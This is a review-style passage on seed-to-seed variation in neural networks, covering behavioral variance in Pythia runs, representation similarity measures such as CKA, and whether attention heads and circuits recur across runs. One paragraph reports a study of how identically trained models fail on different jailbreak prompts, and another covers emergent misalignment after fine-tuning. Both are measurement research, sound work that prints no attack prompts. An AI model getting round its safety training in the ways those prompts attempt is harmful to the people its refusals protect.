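Such large sweeps are expensive when each run means pretraining a language model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of the Pythia models, the largest with 410 million weights. With the originals, this gave ten seeds at each of five sizes. The seed determined the initial weights and the makeup of the training batches.

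Average scores on multiple-choice tests were generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. The peak may have occurred because the models were all giving the same wrong answers. If chance agreement on four-choice questions is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar early rise and fall in the similarity of next-token predictions.

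Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, were clear outliers. Their loss spiked during training and their scores dropped suddenly. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and variance, began to look unusual long before the scores fell. These statistics were of little use as an early warning, however, because reliable predictions of the final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

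Seeds can learn different abilities even when average scores are stable. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. Some seeds never learned to do this at the smaller sizes. All ten learned it at 160 million and 410 million weights, though at different times. These results come mainly from single prompts, where a model succeeds if its top prediction is right, so they are weaker evidence of how broad the ability is.

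Larger models can vary as well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights that differed only in the seed. One run averaged 76.2% and another 68.7%, and on logic questions they scored 56.2% and 35.6%. Changing the seed made more difference than any change to the data or training method that the researchers tried. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. The weaker run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% for the stronger one, so formatting may explain some of the difference. All three runs reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, so the seed affected some behaviors much more than others.

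*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice in one area. Changing the training schedule did not lead to meaningfully different solutions, and differences between runs shrank as the researchers used more test answers, as one would expect from measurement noise. However, the researchers did not vary the seed.

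Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, did vary the seed, in both pretraining and safety training. They gave 150 models with a billion weights the same safety training, then measured how often each model failed to refuse on each of about 3,200 prompts meant to get around it. After correction for sampling noise, the patterns of failure had these average correlations:

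| What differs between two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of examples in safety training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed as well | 0.811 |
| The pretraining data too | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model failed on thus depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data. By rough estimates, however, the data explained 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run 32%, and the seed of the safety training 19%. Two models could therefore have the same average failure rate and still fail on different prompts.

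These results support McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that repeating the pretraining would add variation. The small effect of the later seed seems to conflict with their finding that fine-tuning alone produced very different scores on HANS, but the two studies measured different things. A correlation between patterns does not reflect differences in the overall rate. The safety training also included examples of the kind of behavior that Chang and colleagues tested, whereas ordinary training examples rarely cover the cases in HANS.

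Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models from different seeds were. Small numerical differences during pretraining were apparently enough to change which prompts a model failed on, even with identical initial weights and data order.

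## How similar are the representations of separately trained networks?

Two runs may represent their inputs in similar or different ways, whether or not they behave alike. To measure how similar the representations are, researchers feed both networks the same inputs and compare the activations in a layer of each. The result depends on the similarity measure, because measures vary in which differences they ignore.

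### Four measures and one example

Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for another run. Subtract the average from every column. Researchers commonly compare the two tables in four ways:

- One-to-one matching pairs each neuron in X with a neuron in Y so that the total correlation is as high as possible. It ignores the order of the neurons and the scale of each one.
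- Linear prediction fits each neuron in X as a weighted sum of all the neurons in Y. The score is the share of X's variance that the fit explains. It ignores any invertible linear change to Y, including rotations and stretches, but only rotations and changes of overall scale in X.
- CKA compares how the two networks relate the inputs to one another. Its formula is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. One can get the same number by listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each network and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA ignores rotations and overall scale.
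- Nearest-neighbor overlap finds the k inputs with the closest activations to each input, and averages the share of these neighbors that the two networks have in common. It ignores rotations, overall scale and any other change that keeps each input's distances to the others in the same order.

Suppose the two neurons in run A are f and g, uncorrelated features with a variance of 1. Run B has the same features rotated by 45 degrees, so its neurons are (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2. Each neuron in A then has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in B. But adding B's neurons and dividing by √2 recovers f exactly, and subtracting them instead recovers g, so linear prediction gives a similarity of 1. CKA is also 1, because the rotation doesn't change the dot product between any two inputs' activations.

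Suppose run C keeps f and g in separate neurons but shrinks g to a tenth of its size. Every neuron has a perfect match in run A, but CKA is (1 + 0.01)/(√2 × √(1 + 0.0001)), or 0.71. Some nearest neighbors also change. If one input differs from a third only by 1 in f, and another differs from it only by 2 in g, the first is closer to the third in run A and the second is closer in run C.

| Compared with run A | Best neuron match | Linear prediction | CKA | Nearest neighbors |
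|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run B (rotated) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | All the same |
| Run C (one feature shrunk) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | Some differ |

The next layer's weights can undo either change, as in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, so all three runs could still produce the same outputs.

### Single neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt to match neurons across seeds in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet from different initial weights, and all four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. In the first layer, 17% of one network's neurons had no counterpart in another network with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

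One network might use six neurons for human faces and another five, which would leave one neuron without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron from a small group of neurons in the other network. This worked well in the first two layers, using an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction in the first and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that different runs learn the same subspaces but not the same individual neurons. (A subspace is the set of all activation patterns made by mixing a few directions.) The predictions were poor in the three deeper layers, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations really differed or the fitting procedure had failed.

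Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in language models trained from five seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron, found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. Some correlation would appear by chance in any large layer, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, roughly like a rotation. They counted a neuron as universal if its average highest correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

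Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. The neurons that passed usually had clear meanings. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. They also tended to be active on few inputs and to have large weights. Weight decay had not shrunk these weights, which suggests that the neurons mattered to the network.

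The share depends on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled cutoff exists. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar method to five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training. At step 300,000, the last of these points, 11.3% of neurons passed with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. The share at 0.5 had grown only slightly from 4.7% at step 100,000.

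Most single neurons do not recur, but that doesn't mean 95% of what the networks represent is different. Runs A and B hold exactly the same features, even though no neuron in run A has a close match in run B.

### Whole layers

Before CKA, researchers often compared layers with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly with each other. Its result does not change under any invertible linear transformation of either layer. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this invariance is too broad. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, a linear map can generally turn its activations into any others, so CCA cannot tell good matches from bad ones.

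Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) and tested it on networks that differed only in their initial weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the same layer of the other. Across ten image classifiers, CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). In transformers, the other measures did much better. They also found that wider networks had more similar representations. Most of what two networks shared lay in a small number of high-variance directions, with about ten just before the output, the same as the number of classes.

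The test only requires the right layer to score highest, so the two layers may still differ a great deal. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured this difference in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*. They trained ten copies of an image classifier, changing only the seed of the initial weights, and listed the distances between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images. The lists from different networks agreed closely in the first layer but shared only 44% of their variance in the last layer tested, although the networks' accuracies were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Training on entirely different images from the same classes reduced the agreement by about the same amount.

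Most of the disagreement was within classes. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each class and compared the distances between these averages, the shared variance was 88%. A classifier has to separate frogs from trucks, but nothing in its training objective determines which frogs should be close to one another. The results also depended heavily on the choice of distance. The 44% comes from a correlation-based distance, and Euclidean distance gave 74%.

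### How CKA can mislead

CKA can be high even when two layers have little in common, because directions with a large variance dominate it. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 100 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. Given plenty of inputs, CKA is

100² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = 0.99

Yet linear prediction explains only half of the variance, and the layers share just one direction out of 101.

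Unrelated layers can also get a high score if there are too few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA rises with the ratio of neurons to inputs. For two unrelated layers, each with 1,000 independent and equally active neurons, CKA is about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.01 on 100,000. The overlap of k nearest neighbors expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, however wide the layers are.

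Depth can raise the score too. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks have more opportunities for a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems as follows:

1. Shuffle one network's inputs, so that the rows of the two tables no longer correspond.
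2. Repeat the entire comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers.
3. Do this many times, and find a threshold c that the shuffled scores rarely exceed.
4. Replace the original score s with (s − c)/(1 − c), or with 0 if s is below c.

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

A low CKA is no more conclusive than a high one, because Huang and colleagues sharply lowered CKA in a vision transformer with almost no loss of accuracy.

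### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest case for convergence. It argues that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". It treats images and text as projections of the same underlying world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. On this view, networks become more alike as they improve because they recover more of that world.

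Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect separately trained networks to learn similar representations. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger with size.

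They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world of separate events. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, the dot product between the representations of events a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict. If each event has a probability of 0.1 and they occur together with a probability of 0.05, it is log 5, or about 1.61. A network that sees the events as pictures and one that reads about them would learn the same number, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description. But real observations lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

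Huh and colleagues' main evidence is nearest-neighbor overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better across many tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also shared more nearest neighbors with vision models when the two were given matching captions and images. The highest overlap between language and vision was about 0.16, far above the chance level of about 0.01 for ten neighbors and 1,024 image-caption pairs. Most neighbors still differed, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

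These comparisons vary the architecture, data and objective all at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed. But anything the models share despite these differences probably doesn't depend much on the seed either.

### Local or global agreement

When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction, the trend toward higher CKA in larger models largely disappeared, but nearest-neighbor overlap remained well above chance. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

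Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced part of this result to the correction itself. Larger models may spread their activations over more directions, which raises the chance level of CKA. If the threshold rises faster than the raw score, the corrected score falls. Across the three LLaMA-1 models, the average correlation between model size and CKA with vision models fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction, but with so few models, neither number is strong evidence of a trend. In the Pythia family, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

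Even the trend in nearest neighbors depends on how the activations are processed. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before comparing models. Removing the clipping changed the correlation between model size and neighbor overlap in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family from 0.84 to −0.92.

The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that the overlap between vision and language models drops sharply on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues reproduced this result, finding that with ten neighbors the typical overlap fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. But the ten nearest neighbors in a larger set are closer together, so the comparison tests finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. For four pairs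 of Pythia models that differed in their seeds, the overlap hardly changed as the set grew. Agreement between seeds therefore extends to much finer distinctions than agreement between vision and language models.

These measurements cannot establish that the models converge on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. This is a version of the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a pattern of activity occurs for both dogs and foxes, correlations alone don't tell us whether it means "dog" or "dog or fox". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what representations converge to. These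 objections apply to the claim about reality and leave open whether separately trained networks resemble one another.

### What the data fix and what training picks

Shi and colleagues also worked out exactly what two runs must have in common in a simple case, the linear autoencoder. This network compresses an input x into a shorter vector h = Ex, then approximates the input as Wh. As in the earlier two-layer linear network, any invertible matrix V gives an equally good solution, with VE in place of E and WV⁻¹ in place of W. They proved, under mild conditions, that all the best solutions for a given dataset are related in this way. Every run therefore keeps the same subspace of the inputs, and a linear map predicts one run's activations perfectly from another's. The runs can differ only in V, which sets the coordinates within the subspace.

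How training picks V depends on the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW, which gradient descent with very small steps conserves, just as it conserves a² − b² in the network with one weight per layer. Each eigenvalue λ of this matrix at the start of training determines how much one direction in the subspace gets stretched. Its variance is multiplied by

(λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

(With one weight per layer, this is just the value of a² that satisfies a² − b² = λ and ab = 1.)

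Suppose the subspace holds two features of equal variance. If one run starts with both eigenvalues at 0, both of its factors are 1. If another starts with eigenvalues of 3 and −3, its factors are 3.30 and 0.30. The two runs reconstruct every input identically, but their CKA is 0.77. Training on more data would not raise the CKA, because the eigenvalues come from the initial weights. Shi and colleagues proved that two runs with independent random starts almost surely have a CKA below 1, however large the dataset.

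Weight decay removes this difference because it pushes every run toward the same amount of stretching. Forcing W to be the transpose of E has the same effect. Small initial weights nearly remove it, since the eigenvalues then start close to 0. But V can still contain a rotation, so the runs can have the same distance between every pair of inputs without having a single neuron in common.

Experiments on linear autoencoders matched the theory closely. With ordinary initial weights and no weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on nearest neighbors, distances or CKA to within the chosen tolerances at any dataset size. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably on these measures with 4,096 or more examples. The subspaces agreed reliably at these sizes under every training method.

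The theory was only partly right about nonlinear image classifiers with a linear output stage. With weight decay, distances agreed in all 96 pairs of runs trained on 250,000 images, as predicted. Shi and colleagues expected that without weight decay, nearest neighbors would disagree too often to count as reliable, but the neighbors agreed in all 96 pairs. Differences in the initial weights may therefore matter less in such networks than in linear ones.

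The evidence for agreement across seeds is strongest for shared subspaces and broad relations between inputs, such as which classes lie close together. The evidence for shared subspaces comes mainly from linear networks and certain layers of image classifiers, so they are less certain in the middle layers of large models. Agreement on exact distances depends on how the networks were trained, and agreement between single neurons is weakest. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoder features that rarely recur across seeds lie in subspaces that do recur, so sparse autoencoders may follow a similar pattern. If a language model separates medical text from other text, a model trained from another seed probably will too, but it may well have no single neuron that does so.

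## Do attention heads and circuits recur across language-model runs?

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. The weights for a whole text form a table called the attention pattern. Some heads have patterns that are easy to recognize. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before. An induction head continues repeated text. After "a b c a b", it puts weight on the c that followed the first b and makes c more likely to come next. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks that c as having come after a b.

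Attention patterns are easier to compare across runs than activations. Activations can rotate from one run to the next, but row 5, column 4 of an attention pattern is always how much the fifth token attends to the fourth.

### Matching heads across 1,210 runs

Bali and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward layers, and with the optimizer Adam or AdamW. That makes 24 configurations, and two 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, one per optimizer, brought the total to 26. They trained each of the smaller configurations from 50 seeds and each 12-layer one from 5. They then scored how well each head's attention pattern recurs:

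1. Choose one run as the anchor, and pick a head in it.
2. In another run, compare this head with every head in the same layer. The similarity s is the cosine similarity between the two attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest similarity.
4. Repeat for all the other runs and average the results.

As a formula, the stability of head h is

S(h) = average over runs n of [ max over heads j of s(h, j) ]

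where j ranges over the heads in the same layer of run n. If the best match is 0.9 in one run and 0.6 in another, the stability is 0.75.

In an 8-layer network with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Early and late layers were generally more stable than middle ones, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper networks. The 12-layer networks also trained on different text, and more than four times as much of it, so their wider gap may not be due to depth alone. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches came from about the same depth, though heads in middle layers matched neighboring layers more often.

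AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam, clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer networks and in all networks without feed-forward layers, but only slightly in shallow networks with feed-forward layers. Perplexity was nearly the same with either optimizer, so the difference in stability would not show up in ordinary performance figures.

Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, but its magnitude ranged from 0.03 to 0.96. AdamW also kept the heads' outputs smaller, which fits the idea that growing weights make heads less stable. The AdamW comparison changes only the optimizer, so it is better evidence than the correlation that weight decay affects stability.

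This result seems to conflict with Kwok and colleagues' finding that weight decay makes two nearly identical copies of a network separate more easily. But they measured loss barriers between image classifiers, and two networks can have a barrier between them even if their heads attend to the same tokens.

### Do the unstable heads matter?

A head might differ between seeds because the network does not use it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* describes two such heads in a toy transformer. Removing them had almost no effect, although their weights were about as large as those of useful heads. Training did not push these weights toward particular values, so they differed between seeds and made the networks look less alike than they were.

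Bali and colleagues tested this in their own networks by zeroing one head's output at a time and measuring how much perplexity rose. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the head's stability. The correlation tended to become more negative in deeper layers, so unstable heads mattered more there, relative to the other heads in their layer, than in early layers.

This evidence is weak. Bali and colleagues call the correlations "small and somewhat noisy", and in a layer with eight heads each correlation rests on eight points. With so few points, two unrelated quantities correlate more strongly than 0.7 in either direction about one time in twenty. Bali and colleagues also removed heads only from the anchor run, so the result may not hold for other seeds.

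### What raises the stability score

Keeping only the best match inflates the score. If the similarities between unrelated heads average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 8 independent comparisons will average about 0.64, and the best of 16 about 0.68. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues in their work on neurons, Bali and colleagues do not subtract a chance level, so it is hard to tell how much real agreement a score of 0.70 represents.

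Short prompts raise the score too. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same for every head, and the next few rows leave little room for differences. Compare a perfect previous-token head with a head that spreads its weight evenly over all available positions. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts get longer, and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the drop would occur even if the heads behaved in the same way at every length.

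Another problem is that several heads can share the same match. Suppose a layer in run A has four heads that all attend to the first token, while the same layer in run B has one such head and three unusual ones. If run A is the anchor, all four heads match the same head in run B and score close to 1, but if run B is the anchor, only one head is guaranteed a good match. A layer full of similar heads can therefore look stable even if the runs differ a lot.

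This could explain part of the dip in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues also measured how similar the heads within each layer are, and found the most distinctive heads in the middle layers. Those heads may recur less often, or they may just have fewer near-duplicates to match. Matching each head to a different partner, as weight matching does, would help distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether AdamW makes heads more reproducible or only makes the heads within a layer more alike.

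The residual stream scored higher for similarity between runs than the heads did in every architecture. Bali and colleagues suggest this may be why separate runs give similar outputs despite different heads. But they measured the heads by the cosine similarity of attention patterns and the residual stream by CKA, so the scores are not on the same scale. CKA can be high when two layers share only a few strong directions. The residual stream also carries the input tokens, which are identical for both networks. The residual stream may well be more stable, but scoring the heads' outputs by CKA too would be a fairer test.

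A matching attention pattern also shows only where two heads look. They could still copy different information from the same place.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers need to specify what they mean when they call components of two models the same. He lists five ways in which components can correspond:

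- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space.

In his view, only functional agreement is strictly necessary, but the other kinds make it more convincing that two circuits are the same.

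Trott tested two of the five on previous-token heads, using nine seeds of the Pythia language models at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from short stories and measured how strongly each head attended to the preceding token. He then tracked the highest score in each model over training.

The timing was very consistent. Strong previous-token attention appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 in all four model sizes, and the curves of two same-size models with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The layer containing the strongest heads varied more. In the smallest, six-layer model, they were in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency to be in the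 middle layers.

The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. Even models of different sizes had a correlation of 0.95. There is also no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that appeared at steps 600 and 950 would look simultaneous. Trott notes that he measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use them to make predictions.

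### Heads that tell word senses apart

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads with a more specific function, attending from an ambiguous noun to the word before it. For example, "lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They also tracked how well each model's representations of the noun in the two phrases predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

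In the main version of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the adjective as these predictions improved. Rivière and Trott then disabled the parts of these heads that determine what they attend to. The model's ability to predict the ratings fell clearly more than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer. In Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads, disabling six selected heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, perhaps because other heads perform some of the same functions.

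Repeating the search in nine other seeds of Pythia-14M gave much the same result as the search for previous-token heads. With every seed, attention to the adjective rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

But the two results are not independent, because the adjective always came directly before the noun. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads still attended to "friendly", but the other mainly attended to "of", behaving largely like an ordinary previous-token head. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this test or disable heads in the other seeds. The sweep therefore shows that heads with a certain attention pattern recur, but it does not show that heads that distinguish word senses recur.

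### What determines where a head forms

Heads in the same layer are interchangeable, so a head's number within its layer doesn't identify the corresponding head in a run with a different seed. The order of layers does matter, because a later layer can use the results of an earlier one, but a circuit can still form in different layers in different runs.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies this question in a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. Any two of the layers can form an induction circuit, giving three possible circuits. The initial weights influence which one dominates, but the outcome is hard to predict. Two of the circuits share a component, and each promotes the other's development, while the third competes with both for the same layers.

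In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 144 heads three times. The runs started from the same weights except for the token embeddings, and they also differed in data order and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). To find induction heads, they gave each model random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured how much of each head's attention went to the right place in the first copy. Across the three runs, they found 12 different induction heads, but none was an induction head in all three. No previous-token head appeared in all three runs either. The heads' initial weights therefore did not by themselves determine which heads would take on these roles.

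The three runs shared more induction heads when Fittschen and colleagues started them from a model already trained on 100 million words of English, even though they had replaced its embeddings. The runs had only four different induction heads between them, and three of these appeared in every run. The new training reused the existing circuit instead of building another elsewhere.

They also wrote an induction circuit by hand into an otherwise random model, using measurements from the English model but none of its weights. After 30 million words of training, the new model's median perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 when they started from the English model and 88.4 when they started from random weights. A working induction circuit therefore accounted for the whole advantage of starting from the English model in this early part of training.

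The layers where important heads appear can be more consistent across seeds than the heads themselves. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked heads in ten seeds of Pythia-410M by how necessary and sufficient they were for a syntactic task. At the end of training, the most important head was always in the last third of the network. But the three most important heads changed during training in every run, and the most important one changed in six of the ten. A difference between two seeds can therefore depend partly on when in training they are compared.

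### When an algorithm outlasts its heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether the algorithm also changes when the heads do. They mainly studied indirect object identification. Given a text like "Mary and John were at the market, and John handed an apple to", the model should choose "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found a circuit for this task, and they found a similar one in the Pythia models:

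1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. These include induction heads and, in most of the models, heads that look for duplicate tokens.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

In Pythia-160M, some heads lost their roles during training, though performance hardly changed. One became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. In another task, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday" weakened late in training, just as a head six layers later took over.

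Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had changed by disabling the heads responsible for one step and measuring the effect on the next step or on the answer. They divided this effect by the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed at that point. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. It stayed fairly steady after the circuit had formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

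Tigges and colleagues did not vary the seed, and a change of heads within one run is not the same as a difference between runs. However, models of different sizes could not share initial weights, so their agreement suggests that the algorithm does not depend on one particular initialization. It is less clear that the algorithm is complete, because the study looked for heads with roles already known from GPT-2, and a score of 50% leaves room for other heads to contribute much of the computation. They also warn that harder tasks, which may have more possible solutions, could give different results.

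The algorithm was stable only after all its parts had formed. Dahiya (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that for a time early in training, Pythia models prefer the wrong name, "John", even as their general loss keeps falling. Similar reversals occurred in two separately trained GPT-2 models and in OLMo. An early computation that is later replaced can therefore also recur across runs, and analyzing only the finished models would miss it.

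*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models from four families on the same task without matching their attention heads. In each model, a small set of directions in the activations was enough to give the right answer and reproduced the model's own choice on 95% to 100% of prompts. Some similarity between these sets is inevitable because the models were solving the same task. After the researchers removed everything that the names and sentence templates could explain, the strongest correlation between models averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 for shuffled prompts. A correlation of 0.65 means that even along their best-matched direction, the models share only about 42% of the remaining variance.

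### A common body plan

An even broader comparison measures how all the heads together respond to different kinds of text, without focusing on particular tasks. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Embryology of a Language Model* for four seeds of a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each. Their measure, susceptibility, describes how a head affects the prediction of one token in its context. They made small random changes to the head's weights and recorded the changes in the overall loss and in the loss on that token. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the change in overall loss and the token's loss relative to the average. A negative value suggests that the head promotes the token, and a positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

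Each token thus gets 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues plotted 260,000 tokens with UMAP, which maps high-dimensional data to two or three dimensions while trying to keep near neighbors close together. The tokens formed a long, thin shape, and a token's position along its length mostly reflected whether the heads as a whole promoted or suppressed it. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence gathered on one side as the induction circuit developed. Spaces that follow other spaces formed a separate fin, which suggests that the model tracks the number of preceding spaces.

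All four seeds produced this overall shape, including the fin, but the heads behind it differed:

| Seed | Previous-token heads (layer 1) | Induction heads (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2nd and 5th | 7th and 8th |
| 2 | 2nd | 1st |
| 3 | 5th | 7th |
| 4 | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 4th |

The positions mean little, but the number of heads is a real difference, since with two seeds a pair of heads did the job that a single head did with the other two. The fin also developed differently, as a group of space tokens broke away from the main shape during training with seeds 1 and 2 but not with seeds 3 and 4.

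The shared shape is suggestive, but Wang and colleagues mostly compared the plots by eye and examined only seed 1 closely. UMAP can also distort distances between groups. About 95% of the variance in seed 1 lay along a single direction, which reflects how the heads respond on average, so the plots could look similar even if individual heads differ considerably in what they do. How prominent the fin is probably also depends on the tokenizer, which was the same for all four models.

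### Role, timing, layer or individual head

The roles of attention heads recur most reliably. Previous-token heads developed with every seed Trott tested, and both previous-token and induction heads developed in all four of Wang and colleagues' runs. The steps for identifying the indirect object recurred across model sizes. But these operations are simple and useful, and researchers found them by searching for known patterns. Small models don't always learn even these. Baherwani and colleagues found that, with some seeds, the smaller Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence.

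Timing recurs when the training recipe is the same, but no single number of tokens or steps holds for all language models. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about 1,000 steps, in Pythia models of many sizes. Fittschen and colleagues' model used much smaller batches, so they appeared after only roughly 20 to 40 million tokens, or about 1,300 to 2,600 steps. In Wang and colleagues' main run, they formed mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

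Similar timing is also weak evidence of a similar mechanism. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that language models first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. The same phases appeared in transformers, Mamba and RWKV, and the last two process text without standard attention heads. The timing may therefore depend largely on the order in which patterns are useful for prediction, whatever components a model uses to learn them.

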